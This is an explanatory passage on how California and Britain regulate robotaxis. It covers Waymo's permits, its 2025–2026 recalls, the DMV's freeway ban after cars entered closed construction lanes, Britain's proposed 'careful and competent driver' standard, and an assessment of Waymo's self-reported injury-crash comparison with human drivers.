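A robotaxi company in California needs permission from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The DMV decides whether, where and under what conditions the cars may drive. The CPUC decides whether the company may charge passengers and reviews its plan for keeping them safe.

The DMV issues permits in stages. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a service. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. The California Assembly counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, but only six that had ever received a permit to test without one.

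Waymo went through both approvals to expand its service area. The DMV approved driverless operation in areas including San Diego and Sacramento on 21 November 2025. Waymo then asked the Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area. CPUC (2026) approved the plan effective 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision.

The DMV's April 2026 regulations also let emergency officials electronically close an area to driverless cars. The company must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News reports that the DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars enter a closed area. That is a stronger sanction than a police notice about a single traffic violation, which carries no fine.

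### Waymo's recalls and the freeway bar

A recall doesn't have to involve a visit to a workshop. When a company finds a safety defect, it must report it to NHTSA and provide a remedy, which for a robotaxi is usually new software. Waymo has filed five recalls since December 2025:

| Filed | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | driving past stopped school buses | new software |
| May 2026 | slowing, then driving into standing water on faster roads; 3,791 vehicles | limits on where cars could drive, as an interim measure |
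| June 2026 | entering freeway construction zones; 3,871 vehicles | new software |
| 19 November 2026 | entering closed freeway lanes; 4,488 vehicles | none yet; freeway driving is switched off |
| 19 November 2026 | failing to stay stopped for police hand signals; 4,488 vehicles | new software, finished on 6 November |

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones on 11 and 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. The software sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, and sometimes did not recognise the construction zone at all.

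Waymo stopped freeway driving, decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and had updated all affected cars by 29 June. It reports that it began returning to freeways on 25 June, but *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) dates the return of freeway rides to late July. Both dates can be right if the cars first drove without paying passengers.

After the update, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo then changed its software again to keep cars away from such lanes. Three days later, on 9 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to get round highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

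On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The ban covers both passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that this affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. Waymo still tests on freeways with a specialist in the car, and its driverless taxis still use ordinary streets.

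To return, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and similar conditions, according to Paoletto. The company says it is working with officials on this. It still had no permanent fix on 30 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The DMV does not appear to have lifted the ban since.

The regulator was right not to wait for an injury. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision or an injury, but road workers depend on traffic staying on the other side of the cones, and Waymo had been trying to fix the problem since April. The ban is also much narrower than the suspension Cruise faced, since it removes the cars only from the roads where the problem occurred.

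The school bus recall is another reason to be cautious about software fixes. NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026 because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo installed the update, according to Claims Journal.

A recall doesn't prove that the defect caused an injured person's crash. For example, a recall over how self-driving cars handle freeway cones would do little to help a cyclist hit on a city street.

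### Britain's planned sanctions and safety standard

Once Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is fully in force, the government will be able to restrict, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, in addition to issuing fines and orders. It won't need a criminal conviction first. Later regulations will set the maximum fines.

The Act also provides for independent inspectors who will investigate incidents to learn how to prevent similar ones. As in air accident investigations, their role expressly excludes deciding blame or liability. They will be able to demand information and enter premises. An engineer may speak more openly to such an inspector than to a prosecutor, which could have helped in a case like Cruise's. An injured person will still need a court or an insurer to settle the claim.

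Whether a vehicle gets authorisation in the first place will depend partly on a statement of safety principles. In June 2026 the British government's consultation paper proposed that automated vehicles should be as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It breaks this down into behaviour that examiners can test:

- controlling the vehicle
- anticipating, noticing and reacting to hazards
- obeying traffic rules
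- interacting with other road users
- adapting to road conditions.

Vehicles would also have to stay within the limits of their authorisation and suit the area where they drive. The principles do not cover the handover to a human, which other rules will deal with.

Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard was too low for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. The government replies that nobody has defined a higher standard that it could measure, and that demanding one could delay vehicles that would prevent injuries. It also wants to match a planned United Nations regulation that uses the same standard. A careful and competent driver is already better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

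The government's reasons are sound for deciding when to allow vehicles on the road, but the standard should rise as the technology improves. The paper suggests that officials could use the same list of behaviours to judge a collision and decide on sanctions. After a crash, the list would be more useful than a general promise that a fleet is safe.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo says its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. According to Nusca, the company also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

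Waymo calculated the 82% reduction in injury crashes itself. It counts its injury crashes per million miles, whoever caused them, and compares the result with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas. It takes the human rate from police crash records and traffic data, then adjusts it for unreported crashes and for robotaxis driving more in busy districts. For every 100 injury crashes human drivers would have had, Waymo's cars had 18.

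No outside body appears to have audited the latest figures. Waymo researchers published an earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, in a peer-reviewed journal. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 82% fewer that injured cyclists, according to the consultation paper. Peer reviewers can check the method, but they don't normally investigate each crash. The Swiss Re study of insurance claims isn't independent either, because Waymo took part in it. NHTSA can't easily provide an independent comparison, because it doesn't collect mileage under its order.

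The reduction in injuries is large enough that modest errors in the human rate would not erase it. There is much less evidence on deaths, because at the national rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in only about three fatal crashes over that distance. The figures are also weak evidence about freeways, where Waymo began offering rides to the public only in November 2025. Waymo could therefore have an excellent record on city streets and still have a serious problem at freeway construction sites.

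The comparison is with ordinary drivers, including careless ones, so it doesn't show that Waymo's cars always drive as a careful and competent person would. The British government draws a similar distinction.

A good average also can't show who was at fault in one crash. Some of the 18 crashes in the example above may be entirely the fault of a human who hit a stationary robotaxi, and others entirely the robotaxi's. In version A of the invented crash, the robotaxi is 80% to blame because of how it drove towards the cyclist, and would be even if its fleet had the best record in the world. In the Santa Monica crash, investigators need to know how fast the car was going, when it could first have detected the child and how quickly it braked.

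The average is more relevant to a regulator deciding what to do with the whole fleet. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, banning its cars from every street would probably lead to more injuries, because many passengers would switch to cars with human drivers. That is a good argument for restrictions aimed at a specific danger, such as the bar on freeway driving, but not for ignoring the danger.
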